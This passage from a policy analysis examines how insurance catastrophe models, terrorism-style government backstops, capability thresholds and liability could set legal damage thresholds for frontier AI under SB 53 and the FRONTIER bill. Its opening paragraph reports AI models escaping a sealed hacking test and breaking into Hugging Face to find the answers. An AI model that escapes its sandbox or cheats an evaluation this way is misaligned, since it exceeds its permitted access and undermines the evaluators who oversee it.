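Coverage is less clear for an attack that nobody ordered, the kind SB 53 describes most directly. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their sealed environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to look for the answers. Laux and colleagues group this break-in with bad automated decisions, such as an airline chatbot's promise of a refund that did not exist. CSIS reports that a review of the episode urged companies to check how their policies define a "user", since a definition limited to employees and contractors might leave out an AI agent. Insurance claims could therefore undercount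 the events closest to SB 53's definition.

### Government backstops

Hinton reports that Swiss Re's study with the London School of Economics concluded that extreme cyber accumulation and similar systemic risks "by definition exceed the private-sector risk-bearing capacity". The study recommends combining public money, insurance and financial instruments such as catastrophe bonds. Swiss Re had already raised the idea of a state reinsurer of last resort in 2017, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber risk needs government as insurer of last resort*. A reinsurer stands to gain if taxpayers take on the worst losses, but governments have stepped in before, for nuclear accident risk in the United States in 1957 and for terrorism risk in Britain in 1993 and the United States in 2002.

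The American terrorism programme, TRIP, uses dollar thresholds. Under the terms Congress renewed in 2019, the Treasury Secretary can certify an attack as terrorism only if insured losses exceed $5 million, and the government shares the cost only if certified attacks cost insurers more than $200 million in a year. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance the programme covers. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses. Once total losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor insurers that have met their deductibles have to pay more.

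Suppose an insurer with $1 billion of those premiums faces $700 million of claims from a certified attack. It pays the first $200 million and 20% of the other $500 million, or $300 million in all. The government pays the remaining $400 million. The Treasury must then recover much or all of its spending through surcharges on later premiums, unless the industry's losses exceeded a level set by law (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026).

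Officials apply these triggers after an attack by counting claims, so they do not need to forecast how likely an attack is. They have never had to apply them, because no attack has been certified since the programme began.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) argues that cyber insurance needs its own programme, separate from the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program (TRIP), because most cyberattacks are not terrorism. It adds that TRIP was a response to insurers withdrawing from a market, whereas cyber insurers still sell policies but cannot spread the risk of one event hitting all their clients. Under FDD's proposal, the government would start paying when the industry's total cyber losses in a period passed a fixed amount, and nobody would need to certify who attacked. Insurers would still bear the first losses and a share of the rest, and would have to provide anonymised claims data.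 FDD leaves the dollar amounts to the Treasury.

The proposed programme would cover only what insurers already cover. FDD does not want to force them to insure acts of war that they consider impossible to model, and suggests that the government compensate victims of those acts directly. The insured losses that trigger the programme would therefore exclude losses from some of the most destructive attacks.

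### What a regulator cannot cap

None of these devices changes the cost of the attack. Suppose that each of the 4,000 affected firms in Gen Re's example loses $2 million. The table shows who bears this loss plus the $50 million of ordinary claims, in millions of dollars.

| | Without the sub-limit | With the sub-limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reinsurer | 225 | 225 |
| Insurer | 7,825 | 225 |
| Policyholders | 0 | 7,600 |
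| Total | 8,050 | 8,050 |

The sub-limit shifts $7.6 billion of the loss from the insurer to its clients. A regulator who looked only at insurers' payments for the event would see $400 million, well below SB 53's threshold, instead of $8 billion. The economic loss could exceed $8 billion, which is a ceiling only on claims, because firms can lose more than their policy limits and the calculation leaves out uninsured firms.

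AI developers also shift losses to customers through their contracts. CSIS notes that OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. The customer bears any damage beyond that amount.

A regulator could try to copy Gen Re's arithmetic by multiplying the number of firms that depend on a product by the most that each could lose, but no contract limits that loss. For software that a million firms use, the result passes $1 billion if each could lose slightly more than $1,000. Nearly any model able to attack widely used software would then count as a catastrophic risk, so the threshold would no longer separate dangerous models from the rest. To avoid that, a regulator has to judge how likely the loss is, a step insurers can skip because their contracts limit their losses.

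TRIP does offer a useful method for estimating the size of a loss. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and requires most insurers in the programme to estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and use malware to disable a large cloud provider for up to a week. Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI disasters and argue that insurers' experience of risking money on their estimates would discourage exaggeration.

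Such an exercise would draw on far more insurers than a single vendor's scenario does, and TRIP costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. To help with a damage threshold, though, it would have to cover economic losses as well as insured ones. Like any scenario, it also would not estimate the probability of the attack.

### Whether prices and refusals are evidence of risk

Insurers might still reveal a probability by charging more for a danger they consider likely, or by refusing to cover it. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, makes the strongest case for paying attention to their prices. In the 1970s, with very little data, insurers estimated that serious nuclear incidents would happen about once every 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated once every 20,000. Trout finds that only the insurers' estimate was within the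 right order of magnitude. Trout now works for a company that insures AI, but finished the research before joining.

The nuclear estimate was easier to check than a cyber estimate would be. With about 100 American reactors, the insurers' figure implied a serious incident every four years and the government's implied one every 200 years, so experience could show fairly quickly which was closer. Choosing confidently between two vendors' models of a very large cyber loss could take almost two centuries without such a loss.

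Trout's claim also applies only when insurers knowingly cover a catastrophe. Most have not decided whether they cover AI losses. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, estimated in July 2026 that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that don't mention them.

An insurer that has thought carefully about a catastrophe may still charge almost nothing for it once a sub-limit is in place. The table shows how much the tampered coding assistant should add, on average, to each of the 10,000 premiums in Gen Re's example for three possible probabilities.

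| Yearly chance of the event | Added cost per policy without the sub-limit | Added cost per policy with the sub-limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $800 | $40 |
| 0.5% | $4,000 | $200 |
| 2% | $16,000 | $800 |

Without the sub-limit, the average premium of $15,000 could not cover a 2% chance, so the price would be evidence of the insurer's estimate. With the sub-limit, a twentyfold difference in probability changes the cost by $760, or about 5% of the premium, which ordinary competition for clients could easily hide. Insurers' prices therefore reveal less about the events they fear most when their contracts protect them better.

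Recent American prices fit this pattern. *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) reports that claims rose 20% in 2025 and insurers' losses rose from 48.7% to 53% of premiums. Yet by early 2026 prices had fallen for eight quarters in a row. *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (Recamara, 2026) reports that they were still falling in September.

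The number of policies rose 33%, faster than the number of claims, so claims per policy fell by about 10%. Lower prices for ordinary incidents might therefore be justified rather than careless, although claims per policy could also have fallen because new clients were smaller or bought narrower cover. Neither explanation depends on the chance of a billion-dollar attack. Prices jumped in 2021 after a surge in ransomware, which suggests that insurers base them more on recent losses than on predictions of new kinds of loss.

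An insurer's refusal to cover a risk also does not necessarily mean that it expects frequent losses. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism or sharply limited it because the possible losses were so large and they could not price them. A regulator who treated this as a forecast of frequent, very costly attacks would have been wrong, since the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program (TRIP) has not had to pay for one in more than two decades.

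OpenAI reportedly could buy only about $300 million of cover for AI risks, but insurers have reasons for caution unrelated to hacking. In the database RAND examined, 60% of lawsuits over generative AI concerned intellectual property or the data used to train models.

Reti and Weil argue that unsold catastrophe bonds would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors could have other reasons not to buy them. Reti and Weil acknowledge that an AI disaster would probably also push down technology shares, so the bonds would lose money when investors could least afford it.

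A sold bond is not much easier to interpret. By Reti and Weil's formula, a yearly payment of 12% implies an expected loss of 4% if the risk multiple is 2, but only 1.7% if it is 6. A regulator would learn more by comparing bonds with identical terms from two developers. Investors' general caution would raise both payments, so the difference would indicate which developer investors considered riskier, but not the probability of a billion-dollar attack for either one.

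## Whether estimates this uncertain can support a legal threshold

A regulator cannot cap what an attack costs, and insurers' prices reveal little about how likely a billion-dollar attack is. That leaves the catastrophe models. The argument for basing a legal threshold on their estimates has five premises:

1. The models measure the loss that the law names.
2. The record of past losses can calibrate them.
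3. They represent failures that many firms share.
4. An estimator can separate the AI system's part of the loss from the rest.
5. The uncertainty that remains is small enough to decide on.

If all five premises are true, a developer can compare an AI model's estimated risk with a legal threshold, much as an insurer compares a possible loss with its capital. Each premise faces a serious objection, but several are much weaker for a $1 billion threshold than for a $100 billion one.

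### The five premises

Vendors mostly sell estimates of insured loss, while the state AI laws count damaged or lost property. In Guy Carpenter and CyberCube's costliest scenario, restoring data made up only about 2% of the total. The vendors' software calculates each type of cost for each firm before it applies any insurance policy, so an analyst could add up only the types that a court would count. But the state laws don't settle whether lost income counts or what a "single incident" is.

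In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) ran ten AI incidents through a set of reporting criteria and concluded that rules which assess incidents one at a time miss harm that builds up across incidents. They contrast SB 53 with the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires financial firms to group computer incidents that share a root cause. Catastrophe modellers also define an event by its cause, so losses would be easier to model under a law that borrowed the DORA rule. Such a law would probably treat thousands of ransomware attacks through one software flaw as a single incident.

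The historical record can calibrate a baseline for a legal threshold even though its loss figures are uncertain, because a threshold only requires knowing whether a loss passed it. Half the total in Johansmeyer's dataset relies on one consultancy that did not publish its methods openly, and estimates for NotPetya run from $3 billion to $57 billion. But every one of those NotPetya estimates is above $1 billion, as is every estimate for the MyDoom worm. At a $1 billion threshold, an estimator can therefore count events and ignore most of the disputes about their size. A bigger problem is that the record stops in 2024, so a baseline calibrated on it may be badly wrong about the present.

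Critics can accept that models of shared failure have the right structure and still object that their inputs are guesses. The vendors disagree most about how many firms an event reaches. In an illustrative forecast for the PHP flaws of October 2026, changing one guess pushed the loss past $1 billion. Modellers can reply that leaving shared failure out is worse, because a model that treats a thousand firms as unconnected would almost never show them losing $1 billion in the same year. A loss that large also doesn't require an extraordinary worm. It could come from 20,000 firms losing $50,000 each, so the estimator need not know whether the worst conceivable worm would stop at 15% or 50% of the world's computers.

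At this level of loss, the hardest step is isolating the AI system's contribution. Billion-dollar attacks already had a roughly 20% chance of happening each year before AI. Suppose a new AI model raises that to 21%. Counting attacks could not reveal the change, because it would take about 6,400 years of records for a one-point gap to reach twice the standard error. Researchers can instead compare how well people attack test systems with and without the model, but they then have to choose a baseline for "without". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers measure marginal risk, the difference a model makes, against a variety of baselines.

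European transport regulation uses a strict version of this comparison, in which a new system may add no risk beyond the existing state of the art. An AI law that allowed a small increase over the latest models would be much weaker, because the increases add up. If each of ten successive models adds half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack, each stays within a one-point limit, but together they add five points.

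Whether an estimate is precise enough depends on where the legal limit is. If the limit is 1%, an estimate between 0.001% and 0.05% would show that the risk is below it, even though one end of the range is 50 times the other. An estimate between 0.5% and 2% would not settle the question, although its ends are only four times apart. SB 53 and the laws modelled on it set no limit on probability, so nobody can tell whether an estimate is precise enough. Legislators could add a limit with one amendment, whereas narrowing the estimates could take decades of data.

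### A billion dollars or a hundred billion

In Johansmeyer's dataset, 22 of the 24 events cost at least $1 billion, and none cost more than $100 billion. That share is high partly because he excludes events below $800 million, and the 22 include the accidental CrowdStrike outage. In slides from January 2026, Johansmeyer says that yearly losses from cyber catastrophes have reached about $100 billion only once, more than 20 years ago. A law that totals losses over 12 months would therefore have one precedent at that level, while a law limited to single incidents would have none.

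The table uses only attacks from 2009 to 2024, except that the higher figure in the last row comes from all 24 events.

| Threshold | Attacks that passed it | Rough yearly chance, before AI | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Three to five | 17% to 27% | Whether the AI system contributed |
| $10 billion | One, or none if only NotPetya's traced losses count | About 6%, or unknown | The true cost of NotPetya |
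| $100 billion | None | 0.3% to 8% | How heavy the tail is |

With a threshold of $1 billion, people would mostly argue about causation. If the baseline chance of a billion-dollar attack is 20% a year and a developer sells an AI model for three years, there is a 49% chance that someone carries out such an attack in that time without any help from the model. An attack would therefore be weak evidence that the model was dangerous. Investigators would have to establish whether the attackers used the model and whether a rival's would have worked just as well.

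At $100 billion, the disagreement is mostly about how likely extreme losses are. At a baseline rate of 0.3% a year, an attack that large has less than a 1% chance of happening during the same three years, so one that came soon after a model's release would be good reason to suspect the model. Before the release, though, an estimator would have to choose between probabilities that differ more than twentyfold depending on which past events are used to fit the curve.

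A limit of one added percentage point also means different things at different baselines. It takes a 20% baseline to 21%, but it more than quadruples a baseline of 0.3%. Koessler and colleagues would still state limits in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Regulators can set stricter limits for larger harms. The Dutch nuclear regulator requires an accident that would kill ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely. If a law applied the same rule to money and allowed a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 billion, it would allow a one-in-a-million yearly chance of losing $100 billion. Nobody could show that a model met that limit when estimates of the baseline alone run from 0.3% to 8%.

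### Using risk estimates to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues suggest a way to use uncertain risk estimates without basing release decisions directly on them. A regulator, or the company if no regulator does so, first sets a risk threshold. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps the steps from an AI system's capabilities to the harm, and work backwards to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company tests for it before release.

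For example, suppose the risk threshold is one added percentage point a year for a billion-dollar attack. Analysts think that ten criminal groups a year would use the AI model to try to build a worm, and that one working worm in 50 would cost more than $1 billion. Then:

10 groups × added chance of success × 2% = 1%

The model reaches the capability threshold if it raises a typical group's chance of producing a working worm by more than five percentage points. Researchers could try to measure that increase in trials. If 20 groups would try to make one, the threshold falls to 2.5 points.

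The main argument for starting from risk is that the public cares about risk, and capability is only a stand-in for it. Measuring risk in a common unit, such as expected deaths or dollars, also lets a company compare its cyber safeguards with its biological ones. Setting a limit before estimating the risk makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues add that companies had mostly asked whether a capability could cause great harm, not how likely that was, which can make capability thresholds too strict.

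They mostly doubt the estimates, because there are few past incidents to learn from and the relevant knowledge is split. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about attackers. Companies would also have a reason to produce low estimates. As one remedy, they discuss giving each step of the risk model to a different assessor, so that nobody can easily steer the total. Even with perfect estimates, people would disagree about how much risk to accept. Across industries and countries, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion. They therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions and capability thresholds without determining either.

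Using a capability threshold doesn't make the estimate any more certain. If analysts are wrong about the number of criminal groups by a factor of three, the threshold is wrong by a factor of three too. But setting a threshold lets them argue about that number before a particular product is waiting for approval, when less money depends on the answer. The drawback is that people who later see only a passed test may not realise that the result depends on a guess about criminals.

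Later work has mostly supported the direction but found that companies are slow to follow it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 10% on whether it states its risk tolerance partly in numbers. The framework defines severe harm partly in dollars but gives no probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026) found that developers still use capabilities as a proxy for risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) argues that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" are too imprecise to enforce consistently.

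*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends doing this calculation with Bayesian networks, in which the probability of each step depends on the steps that lead to it. An analyst who learned that twice as many groups had access to a model could change that one number and see the effect on the final harm. This is better than an expert just stating 0.5%, because critics can see which guess they disagree with. But the analyst would still have to estimate the same unobserved numbers as in the worm example.

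### One decision and three estimates

Suppose a law allows a new AI model to add at most one percentage point to the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack. Three teams of catastrophe modellers estimate that the same AI model would add 0.1, 0.5 and 3 percentage points, and no available evidence shows which team is right. Whether the law allows the AI model then depends on how the regulator combines the estimates and who bears the burden of proof.

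| Regulator's rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Use the average | 1.2% | Refuse |
| Use the middle estimate | 0.5% | Allow |
| Use the worst case | 3% | Refuse |
| Developer must prove that the risk is within the limit | One team puts it at three times the limit | Refuse, unless the developer can discredit the 3% |
| Regulator must prove that the risk is over the limit | Two teams put it within the limit | Allow, unless the regulator can discredit both lower estimates |

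Using the average is justified if the regulator thinks each team is equally likely to be right, because the chance of an added attack is then 1.2%. The middle estimate ignores how high the risk would be if the team with the highest estimate were right. But the average depends almost entirely on that team. If its estimate were 2.3%, the average would fall just under the limit, whereas halving the lowest estimate would hardly change it. The regulator can also trust some teams more than others. If it finds the two lower ones equally credible, it should refuse only if it gives the 3% team more than about a 26% chance of being right. Whether that team is so likely to be right is a clearer question for a hearing than which of the three estimates is correct.

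The worst-case rule protects the public if the most pessimistic team is right. However, each new team can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged, so an opponent of the release could stop it by paying for a fourth, more pessimistic estimate. Because plausible cyber models differ so much, the rule might block almost any AI system that is good at hacking.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer leads to the same refusal at first, but gives the developer a reason to produce evidence. The developer can run trials with skilled attackers, or show that its monitoring would catch someone developing a worm. It cannot easily prove how many criminal groups would attempt an attack, because intelligence agencies hold much of that information. A fair rule would require the developer to prove what its model can do and the government to estimate how many attackers there are.

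A refusal also doesn't have to be final. Koessler and colleagues point out that exceeding a risk threshold could instead trigger more safeguards, further tests or a notice to the regulator. If new safeguards cut the added risk by two-thirds, the three estimates become 0.03%, 0.17% and 1%, and the AI model meets the limit under every rule in the table. The regulator can use the highest estimate to decide how much protection to demand without finding out which team was right, which is a better use of an uncertain number than a yes-or-no decision.

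### Weighing benefits against risk in the FRONTIER bill

Under the text of the FRONTIER bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. The bill does not set a maximum probability. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), a sponsor's summary, describes the comparison of benefits and risk as the benchmark for the bill's independent assessors.

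Including magnitude brings back the dispute over the tail, even though the bill's definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion. In dollars, the risk is roughly:

expected yearly loss = added yearly chance × average cost of an event above $1 billion

The average cost is about $5 billion if the tail resembles the seven disasters since 2013 and no loss can exceed $100 billion. It is about $62 billion if the tail resembles all 24 disasters and the maximum is $1 trillion. The table applies both figures to the three teams' estimates.

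| Added yearly chance | Expected yearly loss, lighter tail | Expected yearly loss, heavier tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $5 million | $62 million |
| 0.5% | $26 million | $311 million |
| 3% | $156 million | $1.87 billion |

The largest figure is about 360 times the smallest. An AI model with benefits worth $500 million a year would pass in five of the six cases and fail in the last. If its benefits were worth $50 billion, it would pass in all six.

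The bill doesn't define benefits, and they are hard to measure. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators estimated the benefits of aviation from airlines' revenue to help set their own limits. For an AI model, revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery, and it would overstate the model's contribution if customers could get nearly the same service from a rival.

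A more basic weakness is that the test requires nothing further once the benefits outweigh the risks. In the $50 billion case, a $10 million safeguard that halved the risk would clearly be worth its cost, but the test would not require it. Many industries, including nuclear power and shipping, follow a rule that would, under which they must keep reducing risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the gain. Adding that rule to the bill would also make the decision less sensitive to the estimates, because a cheap and effective safeguard is worth having under almost any of them.

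### The bill's licensed assessors

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The organisation would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards meet the benefit-risk test. Each licence applicant would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and a Commerce official would have to find every part of the plan adequate.

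The best argument for this arrangement is that Congress cannot write good technical tests for a technology that changes every few months. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for licensing assessors instead of putting detailed standards into law. Fathom, an organisation that supports independent verification, expects competing assessors to improve their methods, and its chief executive wants them "accountable for real-world outcomes".

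That accountability would work well for common failures and badly for rare ones. Suppose an assessor approves an AI model on the strength of the 0.1% estimate when the truth is 3%. There is a 74% chance that ten years pass without an attack that the model made possible. Even if an attack came, it would be hard to blame on the model because of the 20% baseline. The assessor could lose its licence if a model it approved had failed the test, but whereas insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, the assessor would be immune from almost all lawsuits. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, so nobody could sue an assessor over a billion-dollar loss in which no one was hurt.

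Developers would also choose their assessors, so they could look for one whose method gives low estimates. The bill requires assessors to be independent of the AI industry, and a government auditor would report on the market every year. More usefully, the Commerce official could order another assessment to reproduce or validate a finding. The official could routinely use that power to have two assessors estimate the same risk, which would at least show how much their estimates differ.

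An assessor cannot stop a release, but if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model for up to 45 days in most cases, and afterwards for renewable periods of 90 days. At a hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the first order, which is probably a light burden. A court could overturn a later order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. A Secretary who relied on the 3% estimate and explained why might well win.

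The word "imminent" may also restrict this power less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, that includes a risk that exists now even if the attack could be years away.

AI companies disagree about how much power an evaluator or regulator should have. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release, while the government in Anthropic's proposal could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. The estimate behind a test has to be more reliable if failing that test can block a release.

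### Alternatives to a damage threshold

**Capability thresholds** depend on something testers can measure before release, so testers don't have to decide whether lost income is property or how many attacks make up one incident. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that any useful threshold is a compromise between what should attract scrutiny and what people can measure. Capability thresholds fit that description well, and most companies already use them. They are least suited to harm that needs no new ability. If a model only makes ordinary criminals more efficient, a test of whether it can carry out a whole attack alone might not detect the danger.

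With **fixed scenarios**, every developer would analyse the same attacks. A regulator would write the scenarios and supply most of the numbers. Suppose the regulator uses the illustrative PHP forecast, in which attacks work on one in ten versions of the software and the loss is $250 million. One developer might find that its AI model raises that share to one in four, for a loss of $625 million, and another might find that its model raises it to one in two, for a loss of $1.25 billion. Both use the same numbers for everything else, so the difference between their estimates comes from the AI models.

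This approach isolates the AI system's contribution better than the other approaches do, and nobody has to estimate the scenario's probability. The administration is manageable, since the US Treasury already requires insurers to analyse a hypothetical terrorist attack each year. Regulators could avoid arguments over which financial losses count by measuring the result in units other than dollars. Gomez and colleagues point to DORA's reporting criteria, which include more than 100,000 affected clients and an outage longer than 24 hours.

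A legal threshold based on a fixed scenario covers only attacks that someone has thought of. Developers might also train their models to refuse the published scenario and little else, so regulators would need to change it often and keep some versions secret. Without a probability, regulators cannot judge whether refusing to approve a model is justified.

Liability after the event doesn't require a regulator to forecast losses. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that strict liability would give developers a strong reason to make models safe before release, and that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the company. The institute's bill would also hold developers who publish their model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, liable for five years after release. The FRONTIER bill would stop states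 from imposing new rules on developers about transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but it doesn't list liability, so a state might still be able to adopt the institute's bill.

Existing liability law already does part of what a legal threshold would do. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court found that a reasonable owner would have had one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo. A court could reason the same way about a cheap safeguard that an AI developer left out. Nuclear operators are also liable for harm that other people cause if the operators' security was inadequate, which is similar to the situation of a developer whose model criminals misuse.

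Liability is most promising for losses of around $1 billion, which a large developer could pay. The difficulty there is proving causation, which even strict liability requires. For a loss of $100 billion or more, causation might be easier to prove, but the developer might not have enough money or insurance to cover the loss. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American nuclear operators' liability at the most insurance the industry can buy, and Kierans and colleagues note that the cap does not limit the harm itself.
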